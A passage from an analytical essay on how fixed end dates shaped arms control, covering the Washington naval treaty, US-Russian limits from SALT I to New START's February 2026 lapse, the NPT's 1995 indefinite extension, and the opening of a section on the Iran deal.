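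His reaction in 1922 is also good evidence that the expiry date was not the underlying cause of the trouble, since the navy wanted a better ratio before there was any expiry to plan for. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* goes further, arguing that Japan's naval leaders "wanted an arms race". From mid-1933, according to *Return to great power competition*, the navy also campaigned publicly through a stream of booklets and pamphlets.

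If the Washington Treaty had been indefinite, with any party free to end it on two years' notice, Saito's letter would have ended it on 29 December 1936, two days earlier than it actually ended. Japan could also have given notice much sooner, for example when it invaded Manchuria in 1931. Under the actual clause, notice in 1931 would not have ended the treaty before the end of 1936. The 1936 date therefore protected the limits from early termination for more than thirteen years after the treaty entered into force.

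The five governments probably would not have signed a treaty with no exit, and such a treaty probably would not have restrained a Japan that had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Japan also had no prospect of changing the ratio under the Washington Treaty's own rules. It let any party call a conference if circumstances affected that party's security, and provided for another after eight years to consider new technology, but any amendment needed mutual agreement. The Americans and British could therefore keep the ratio by refusing to change it. Once expiry approached, Japan could instead block any new agreement that included all three navies.

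The other powers did not try hard to save the treaties. Roosevelt did not send his secretaries of state and the navy to the last conference, as Hoover had done in 1930, and Britain's prime minister did not take part. Both governments thought they could win a naval arms race. The United States would also be free again to fortify its Pacific islands once the treaties ended. Congress had approved more than a hundred new ships in 1934. Government spending on warships, which had seemed wasteful in the 1920s, now looked like a way out of the Depression. The U.S. Naval Institute's history concludes that the limits collapsed because the ideas, economics and politics behind them had changed.

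Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, puts more weight on coverage, arguing that the breakdown showed how vulnerable a system is when it leaves out any relevant country or technology. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that arms control usually ratifies what states have already decided. If so, duration clauses matter little, because limits will last as long as the political support behind them. Costlow's argument fits Washington in 1922, when Congress was already turning against the cost of battleships, better than London in 1930, where the treaty held Japan's navy to limits that its own naval staff had opposed to the end.

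The end date seems to have determined when the battleship race began more than whether it began. The evidence is stronger for Japan than for Britain. If Japan had been content with its ratio, the Washington Treaty would have continued by default, and Britain's new ships would have been replacements within agreed totals.

### What the limits and the notice achieved

For about fifteen years, the Washington Treaty kept governments from building warships they had fully intended to build. Japan had planned 18-inch guns before 1922 but did not lay down a ship to carry them until November 1937. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, present-day historians generally agree that the limits saved money and improved relations between the powers, though they did not stop navies from competing over design and tactics. Hall credits the limits with unintentionally letting Britain give up naval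 supremacy to the United States with very little friction, because both countries could call it parity.

The notice rule gave governments two years to respond to Japan's decision. On the day of the notice, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) pointed out in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that the treaty remained in force and that governments could use the time to consider what should follow. They used it to negotiate a new treaty, which the United States, France, Britain and most of its dominions signed on 25 March 1936, nine months before the old one expired. The new treaty kept a limit on the size and guns of individual ships but dropped the ratios and total tonnages. Like the two earlier treaties, it had an end date, 31 December 1942. Under the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, Britain had to start consultations on a successor in the last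 quarter of 1940, by which time Europe was at war.

The two years were less useful as a warning of what Japan would build. While the Washington Treaty was in force, each power had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement battleship and laid the keel, and how large the ship would be. The powers did not have to disclose early designs, and the duty lapsed with the treaty, before Japan ordered the *Yamato*. Japan then built the class in such secrecy that American naval intelligence learned the names *Yamato* and *Musashi* only in late 1942. In July 1945, three months after the *Yamato* sank, it still wrongly listed the class with 16-inch guns.

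## US and Russian nuclear limits with fixed terms, 1972 to 2026

The naval limits expired once, while the limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons have expired three times since 1972 before a successor was ready. After the first two lapses, in 1977 and 2009, neither side rushed to exceed the old limits. The third lapse came on 5 February 2026, so there are only ten months of evidence about its consequences.

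All these agreements cover strategic weapons, which have the range to reach the other country's territory. Some limit warheads, while others limit launchers, meaning intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. One missile can carry several warheads, so a cap on launchers can still allow the number of warheads to grow a lot.

### From SALT I to START I

| Agreement | In force | Term | What followed |
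|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | October 1972 to October 1977 | Five years | Both sides kept to the limits informally |
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | 15 years, extendable by five years at a time | 14 months without inspections, then New START |
| SORT | June 2003 to February 2011 | Until the end of 2012 | New START replaced it early |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | No successor so far |

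Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences and had no end date. The other was an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement. It would expire after five years even if they had not finished.

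The United States and the Soviet Union had not finished negotiating SALT II when the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, so each announced that it would keep observing the limits as long as the other did. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both sides broadly kept to that treaty too until 1986, when the Reagan administration, accusing the Soviet Union of violations, abandoned the SALT limits. The informal restraint had lasted about nine years, nearly twice the Interim Agreement's five-year term. It required fairly little of either side, though, because SALT I did not cap warheads, and both countries spent the 1970s fitting several of them to each missile.

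START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Its duration clause required the parties to meet at least a year before the end date to consider an extension, and allowed them to extend the treaty for five years at a time, as often as they liked. They chose not to extend it because both wanted a new treaty, but they didn't complete the new one in time. START I expired on 5 December 2009, four months before Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START and 14 months before New START entered into force.

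The White House tried to cover the gap by proposing a short political pledge not to build beyond START's limits, according to the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. The two presidents issued a statement about working together in the spirit of START, and inspections stopped.

The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) was still in force but was little help. Its ceiling of 2,200 deployed warheads applied only from 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It also had no new verification provisions, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* points out.

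Neither gap seems to have done much damage. In both 1977 and 2009, the two governments were already well into negotiating a successor treaty, and either could lose it by building too much in the meantime. The renewal model above relies on the same incentive, but here the reward for restraint was a new treaty instead of another term of the old one.

### New START and its single extension

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the limit on total launchers was meant to stop either side from keeping spares that it could quickly bring into use. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

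New START entered into force on 5 February 2011, but the parties had seven years to meet its limits (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), so the full limits applied for only eight of the treaty's 15 years. Verification started much sooner. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two countries carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications before verification broke down.

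New START's original term ended in February 2021, and the treaty let the parties extend it once, by up to five years, if both agreed. In the last months of 2020, the first Trump administration tried to use this requirement to win concessions. It offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. President Biden agreed with Putin on the full five years two weeks after his inauguration, two days before the treaty would have expired.

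An end date is supposed to give dissatisfied parties a chance to correct an agreement. The United States objected that New START did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range tactical weapons, and it could use the treaty's approaching expiry to press for changes. Instead, the treaty was extended for five years with the same text. The threat to let it expire was not very effective because Russia could wait for the next US president.

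New START allowed only one extension, which was used in February 2021. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis said in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) that it "cannot legally be extended". To keep binding limits beyond 2026, the two governments would have had to negotiate a new agreement, and a new treaty would have needed the approval of two thirds of the US Senate. The drafters may have allowed only one extension to force a proper replacement, but this also meant that five years of bad relations would be enough to end the limits.

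### The last five years

Inspections under New START stopped when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before Russia resumed participation, and he wanted France and Britain included in future arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States stopped sending its own in response.

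Russia did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required three months' notice, and said it would stay within the limits. Its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the maximum. The State Department later concluded that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it for part of the year. The department had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach.

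From 2021 both sides knew the exact end date and knew that no further extension was possible. They gave up verification, but the limits more or less held, which is a better outcome than backward induction would predict. The end date also doesn't explain the suspension very well. Putin's stated reason was the war, and he would have had the same reason under a permanent treaty.

The end date had a clearer effect on planning in Washington. In October 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to deploy more warheads. In March 2025 the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, urged the navy to reopen launch tubes on its ballistic missile submarines by March 2026. The navy had closed four of the 24 tubes on each submarine to comply with New START. In July 2025 Congress voted $62 million for the work, to take place after 1 March 2026. That date was 24 days after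 the treaty would end.

This resembles the British Admiralty ordering guns before the naval limits expired, but on a very small scale. The $62 million is less than 0.01 per cent of the $946 billion that the Congressional Budget Office expects US nuclear forces to cost from 2025 to 2034. China's growing arsenal was also a motive, and would have been one even without an expiry date. Russia publishes much less about its nuclear budget, so it may have made similar preparations without outsiders knowing.

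On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Warning about American plans for missile defence, he said that interceptors in space could nullify the effort and that Russia would respond (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy [NIPP], 2026). Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government sent no formal reply before the treaty expired more than four months later.

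### What either side could add, and what it has added

Both countries keep thousands of warheads in storage and have missiles that carry fewer than they could. Putting stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers is called uploading. The table shows how many warheads each side could add. The numbers come from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals. The Russian preparation times come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

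| Weapons | Extra US warheads | Time needed | Extra Russian warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 | Several years for some of the work | About 400 | Several years |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | Many months | 200 to 300 | Months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks | Hundreds | Hours or days |

In the extreme case, both deployed arsenals could nearly double, but the Federation considers a maximum upload highly unlikely. A submarine with every missile fully loaded is less flexible because its crew can't launch just a few warheads. Live weapons on bombers are more exposed to accidents and theft. Both countries are also years behind schedule in replacing most of their missiles, submarines and bombers, and uploading would compete with that work for people and facilities.

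No increase on either side had become public by early December 2026. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. American officials have said that the United States could deploy more warheads, but not that it will. The day after the treaty expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States had non-deployed warheads it could draw on if the president ordered it (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The US Air Force has said it is ready to load several warheads on each ICBM if told to. In August, two senior Pentagon officials previewed a review of nuclear strategy without saying whether the deployed strategic force would grow (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). At the end of October, *A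 Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026) still argued that the administration would be right to upload.

In September 2026, BlackSeaNews' *Россия увеличила до 9-летнего рекорда число готовых к пуску ядерных боеголовок* reported that Russia had raised its number of launch-ready warheads to a nine-year high. It cited the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), but SIPRI's figures are for January 2026, before New START expired. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), in SIPRI's yearbook, puts the world total of deployed warheads about 100 higher than a year earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to a reassessment of Russian deployments and to new Chinese and Indian ones.

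The estimates are also too rough to reveal a small breach. In March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596 is 46 above the treaty limit even without bombers, yet they judge that Russia appears to be below the limits. Both the estimate and the judgment are reasonable given the margin of error. Much the same small team produced these estimates, the SIPRI figures and the table above, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

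The short preparation times may help explain the calm. In the model above, a state that needs two years to prepare has to start before it knows whether the limits will survive. The US and Russia can each load bombers within days or weeks, so neither has to move first to avoid being helpless. Submarines and ICBMs are more worrying, because if one side spent a year quietly adding warheads to them, the other would need many months to catch up after it noticed. Lewis expected American submarines to start leaving port with more warheads, and he pointed out that the Russians would not know.

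### Ten months without a treaty

On the day New START ended, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Axios reported the same day that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months while talks began. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that Washington had proposed multilateral talks. China's disarmament ambassador had already ruled out joining disarmament negotiations at this stage, saying that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first.

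It is still not entirely clear whether the United States has turned down Putin's offer. Kristensen and colleagues report that Yeaw rejected it in a statement after the treaty expired and called New START a bad deal. Lewis, writing in November, says Washington never formally answered, and that this offended the Russians more than a refusal would have.

By late September the talks had not started. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said they should have begun "yesterday", since a replacement would take a long time to negotiate, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization declared their regret that nobody had taken up the Russian proposal, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media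 outlet.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which their countries had already said with Britain and France in January 2022. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That promise was new, and it included China, which has long resisted formal nuclear talks with Washington. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration contained no arms control commitments and no timetable.

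Putin offered to keep to the limits for one year, until 5 February 2027, and said that Russia would then decide whether to continue. Lavrov gave no end date but made Russia's restraint depend on American behaviour. In 1977 both governments announced that they would keep to the limits, but this time only Russia has. The two governments have also not agreed on what counts as a deployed warhead now that the treaty's definitions no longer apply.

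### Whether the treaty had stopped fitting

Those who welcome the lapse argue that New START was built for a world with two large nuclear powers. In *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, the former Pentagon official Austin Long calls today's security environment "night and day" compared with the one in which the treaty was negotiated. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more, and Lewis expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. If China deploys what it builds, a limit that holds the United States level with Russia leaves it with fewer deployed weapons than Russia and China combined. Long therefore wants to add a modest number of warheads to existing US delivery systems to cover the growing number of targets in China.

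Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that the treaty cut only American deployed forces, because Russia was already below the limits when they took effect, and that Russia habitually violates arms treaties. Russia also has up to 2,000 tactical warheads that the treaty never covered.

China's nuclear buildup is a problem for a bilateral treaty, but it isn't clear that solving it required the treaty to expire. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 1,419 deployed warheads in March 2023, 131 below the limit. If it had wanted to exceed the limit, it could have withdrawn on three months' notice. Larger American forces may not help for long. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser whom the Council also interviewed, asks why Russia and China wouldn't add weapons too. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, warned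 the Senate in February that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads to existing missiles.

The expiry of New START on 5 February 2026 ended little verification in practice. Inspections had stopped nearly six years earlier and data exchanges three years earlier, and some critics were already calling it a zombie treaty. The expiry did end the legal limit, a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites, a commission for settling disputes, and the legal basis for resuming inspections. Losing that legal basis may matter most. If relations improve, the two governments will have to negotiate and ratify a new agreement before inspections can resume, whereas under New START Putin could have decided to end the suspension.

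New START had no run-off provision to keep some duties in force after its limits expired. Its inspections and notifications would have been useful even to governments that no longer wanted the limits. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen from a narrow figure to a range. Commanders then plan for the top of the range and ask for more weapons. If he is right, losing data can start a build-up even if neither side wants one.

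A permanent treaty might not have survived either. The ABM Treaty had no end date and lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration, but the first Trump administration left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned. Both lasted about twice as long as START I or New START, but withdrawal under their exit clauses ended them just as an expiry date would have.

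Under a fixed term, the side that wants to keep the treaty has to act. If New START had been indefinite, Trump would have had to give notice, explain why, and take the blame from allies and Congress. He might well have done so, as he had before. In 2026 he only had to leave a letter unanswered. Madison wanted silence to count as consent to an existing law, whereas New START expired because of it. Ten months after the lapse, it has not produced the better treaty that supporters of letting New START expire hoped for, but New START itself took about a year to negotiate between two governments that both wanted it.

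### A pledge to stay below 700

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, Lewis proposed a way to restore one of the limits without a treaty. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers for as long as the other two did. Each would publish a list of the systems it counts. The pledge would need no inspections because satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers. That would remove one of the reasons Moscow gave for refusing in 2009.

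The pledge would not require any country to make cuts. In the last figures that Washington and Moscow exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or about 642 if it loads every launcher. He presents the pledge as a way to gain time for talks before new programmes become too hard to cancel.

He acknowledges that New START's counting rules fit China's half-empty silo fields awkwardly and that the pledge would not limit warheads at all. SALT I also capped launchers but not warheads, and the number of warheads on them multiplied during the 1970s. A launcher cap still limits that growth, because each missile can carry only so many warheads.

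The pledge might also conflict with work that Congress has already paid for. The United States could add 41 launchers to its 2022 total before it reached 700. Reopening four tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines would add 56, or 48 even with two submarines out of service for repairs. If the navy reopens and fills all these tubes, the United States will have to retire other missiles or bombers to keep the pledge.

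## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: from a 25-year term to no end date

New START ended because its parties did not replace it in time. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, also began with a limited term. When its first 25 years ended in 1995, its members made it permanent.

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, entered into force in March 1970 and now has 191 members. It sets different rules for the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five may not help anybody else to get one, and in Article VI they promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).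 Article VI has no deadline, so a permanent treaty could leave the non-nuclear states waiting forever for the five to disarm.

### Who wanted an end date

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a permanent treaty. Their separate drafts of 1965 and their joint draft of August 1967 had no end date, according to the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. The United States worried that a nuclear-armed ally could drag it into a catastrophic war, while the Soviet Union worried that several of its neighbours might get the bomb.

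The states that pressed for a short term were ones that could have built a nuclear weapon. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020) lists Italy, West Germany and Switzerland among the countries that observers in the 1960s thought technically able to build one within ten years. In October 1967 West Germany's foreign minister, Willy Brandt, suggested five-year renewals to the US Secretary of State. A Swiss memorandum argued that nuclear science was changing too unpredictably for an indefinite commitment, and that a fixed term would give the nuclear powers time to take concrete steps to limit their own arms.

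Italy argued publicly against a treaty of unlimited duration. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967), the Italian delegate, Caracciolo, told the negotiators in Geneva that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity". He compared an unlimited treaty to an iron corset that might burst when conditions changed. He proposed a term of X years, with the number left open, that would renew automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice.

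American officials had already answered a similar Italian idea that July. Italy wanted to let states leave after the first review conference, five years in, and two of its three suggested wordings did not require them to give a reason. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) warned that states could start preparing to build weapons while the treaty was still in force, and that others might then feel they had to do the same. An Italian diplomat, Rinaldo Petrignani, replied that inspections would prevent this. His American counterpart explained that the treaty banned only the manufacture of weapons. A state could legally run reactors and stockpile plutonium, and inspectors could detect nothing wrong until it diverted the material. Petrignani said he now understood this argument, which the Americans called the "eight months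 pregnant" argument.

Officials were discussing this problem of preparation time nearly sixty years ago. According to the American paper, there would also be a long gap between the expiry of one treaty and the conclusion of the next, and by then it might be too late to stop new nuclear powers from emerging.

American officials disagreed about how long the treaty should last, though. In 1966 Adrian Fisher, the same agency's deputy director, had suggested a term of five or ten years followed by a conference on renewal. He thought potential nuclear states would find the treaty easier to accept if they did not have to give up the bomb permanently.

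### The choices in Article X.2

The negotiators received a compromise text in January 1968. Article X.2, as reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, required a conference 25 years after entry into force to decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". The decision was to be taken "by a majority of the Parties to the Treaty."

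The conference could make the treaty permanent, extend it once for a fixed period, or extend it for a series of periods. As Timerbaev points out, it could not choose to end the treaty after 25 years. It was less clear what would happen if no option won a majority, since Article X.2 does not cover that case. The decision also required a majority of all parties, including any that did not attend.

Individual states could leave at any time under Article X.1, but they had to give three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardized their supreme interests.

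More states joined the NPT in the early 1990s, as the end of its 25-year term approached. This is the opposite of what would be expected if a known date made states prepare to break out. France and China joined, as did South Africa, which had secretly built a few bombs and then dismantled them. Algeria joined months before the 1995 conference. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of this, but a state hoping for the limits to lapse also had little reason to wait for the conference, which had no power to release any state in 1995.

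### How the members made it permanent

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, with 175 of the 178 parties attending. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) lists three proposals. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 103 sponsors, and later 111. Indonesia and 13 other states wanted rolling 25-year periods, with a new conference at the end of each. Mexico also wanted indefinite extension, but with procedural additions, according to InDepthNews' *25 years after the indefinite extension of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

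Canada had enough support to win, since a majority of the 178 parties was 90. But many delegations wanted consensus on such an important decision, and the parties could not agree on how to hold a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead sought consensus that a majority existed. On 11 May he asked for objections, heard none, and declared the extension adopted.

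Several governments objected as soon as they could speak. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers. He argued that rolling 25-year periods would have amounted to indefinite extension while preserving a legal basis for judging whether those powers had kept their promises. Nigeria's delegate thought permanence removed the urgency of disarmament talks. Egypt and Syria refused to support an indefinite commitment while Israel, which had nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty.

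Malaysia also believed that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. This is doubtful, because at least 22 of the 111 sponsors would have had to abandon Canada's proposal to defeat it, and China and South Africa supported indefinite extension without sponsoring it. The complaint about pressure is stronger. Iran's delegate said that the nuclear powers and their main allies had sought support "by any means possible". *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American dominance after the Cold War allowed Washington to entrench a regime that many states considered unjust, with less need to compromise than scholars usually assume. Powerful members can influence a single vote on permanence just as they can influence a renewal.

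### What the non-nuclear states got in return

The objectors gained something from the conference. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that South Africa and Indonesia had insisted on linking the extension to other commitments. The conference adopted two more decisions and a resolution on the same day.

One decision strengthened the review process. The treaty had allowed a majority of parties to call a review conference every five years. The decision required these conferences to take place, with ten-day preparatory meetings in each of the three preceding years, and to set goals as well as look back. Canada's ambassador called the result "permanence with accountability" and compared it to visiting the dentist four years out of every five.

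The other decision listed principles and objectives. Negotiators were to complete a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and start work on a ban on producing material for bombs. The nuclear powers would make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Exporters would supply nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accepted IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities.

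The resolution called on every state in the Middle East to join the NPT and work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It did not name Israel. Kimball and Rydell think the conference had to deal with this issue for the extension to go through without a vote.

The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) notes that the extension changed the treaty's legal duration, while the rest of the package was only politically binding. Iran called the extension "conditional", but the nuclear powers treated each decision as independent, and no clause allowed anyone to cancel the extension if the nuclear powers broke their word.

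China tested a nuclear weapon four days later. In June, France announced up to eight tests. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force, and there is no ban on producing bomb material. After 2005, many exporters followed an American initiative and ignored the inspection requirement for India. Israel remains outside the NPT, and the Middle East has no weapon-free zone. American and Russian arsenals did shrink a great deal, but START I had entered into force five months before the extension, so little of that reduction was due to the 1995 promises.

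### Whether it was a good bargain

Making the treaty permanent meant that non-nuclear states did not have to decide again, on a known date, whether to stay non-nuclear. PIR Center's *Nonproliferation Hockey League* quotes the Russian scholar Alexey Arbatov, who considers this the main benefit of permanence. He speaks of a decision every five years, although the rival proposal in 1995 was for one every 25. Even at 25-year intervals, each decision date would have made states wonder what their neighbours were planning, and a worried government can legally hedge with a reactor programme.

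The indefinite extension took away the non-nuclear states' best leverage over disarmament, though it had always been rather weak. They could not use Article X.2 to end the treaty in 1995, and a short extension would have endangered the protection the NPT gives them from one another. The approaching date had also done little for disarmament. By Malaysia's own figures, the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads in 1995, up from 38,700 in 1970.

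The non-nuclear states' leverage produced results only at the very end, when the nuclear powers needed their support to make the treaty permanent. The non-nuclear states then gave up that leverage in exchange for promises. They could have demanded more first, but if they had delayed the extension until the test ban entered into force, they would still be waiting, and the NPT might have lapsed.

Making the treaty permanent looks like the right choice for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but a poor one for getting rid of them. Whether the benefit to non-proliferation outweighs the harm to disarmament depends on how much disarmament a second deadline could have produced, which, judging by the first 25 years, is probably not much.

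### Reviews instead of an end date

The members have held six review conferences since the extension. Only two agreed on a substantive final document.

| Conference | Agreed document | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda and earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes | Twenty-two actions on disarmament |
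| 2015 | No | The United States opposed a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | The United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran |

One expert in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* credits permanence with making the agreements of 2000 and 2010 possible. That is difficult to show. According to NTI's *The NPT Review Process*, two of the five conferences up to 1995, those of 1975 and 1985, agreed on a final declaration of this kind. The record since then is much the same, at two out of six.

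The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to seek agreement. As Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, and the draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this wording and wanted the document to condemn US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet decided not to put the draft forward.

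The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked even that, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The draft had already lost much of what the non-nuclear states wanted. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the changes left out or weakened a statement that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Malaysia and Nigeria had voiced the fear in 1995 that extension would imply indefinite possession.

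Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that these meetings should not focus on such issues. Changing the agenda might help, but consensus would still give every member a veto. A member that uses its veto risks little, because the treaty continues whatever happens. According to РИА Новости's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026), Russia's foreign ministry said after the 2026 conference that the lack of a final document was no tragedy. The ministry was right in the narrow legal sense, since every obligation remained in force. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

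Reviews are also a poor substitute for expiry because they can't change the treaty's terms. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's governing board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### North Korea leaves

Making the treaty indefinite did not keep North Korea in it. North Korea joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, and suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of the required three months' notice. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

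North Korea first tried to leave during the treaty's original 25-year term, and it left for good after the 1995 decision made the treaty permanent. Neither arrangement stopped it, because the right to withdraw under Article X.1 applied in both periods.

Before the treaty opened for signature, an American analyst warned in a State Department paper, described in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, that a state could legally come close to a weapon under the treaty, withdraw, and quickly finish building one. North Korea's route was not legal, since the IAEA had found it in breach of its inspection agreement in 1993. Still, North Korea is the only member to have left in more than 56 years.

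### One decision or many

Article X.2 gave states a long trial and then a single majority decision, unlike a mandate that comes up for renewal indefinitely. If Brandt had got his five-year renewals, the NPT would have needed eleven by now. If each had a 95 per cent chance of success, the treaty's chance of surviving all eleven would be about 57 per cent.

Indonesia's rolling periods would have been much safer, because they would have required only one more decision so far, in 2020. The pandemic delayed that year's conference until 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it ended without agreement because of a dispute over a nuclear power plant. An extension might well have passed anyway if it needed only a majority. But any government considering building a bomb would have had a date to plan around, and the nuclear powers would have had a reason to offer something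 on disarmament before that date.

The 25-year term gave states time to learn how the bargain worked in practice. Under Koremenos's theory, such a term suits states that are uncertain. It did not help them fix problems they discovered after 1995. Members that want something in exchange for making a treaty permanent therefore need to get it before the vote, or write into the treaty what happens if the others fail to deliver.

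## The Iran nuclear deal: limits that ended in stages

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an automatic penalty for a party that broke its commitments. The non-nuclear states did not get such a penalty in 1995. The deal's limits would have expired in stages over 25 years. The power to impose the penalty also had an end date, and this was the deadline that led governments to act.

Iran agreed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which uses centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90. The same centrifuges can produce both, which is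 why the NPT's negotiators worried about states that could prepare legally to build a bomb.

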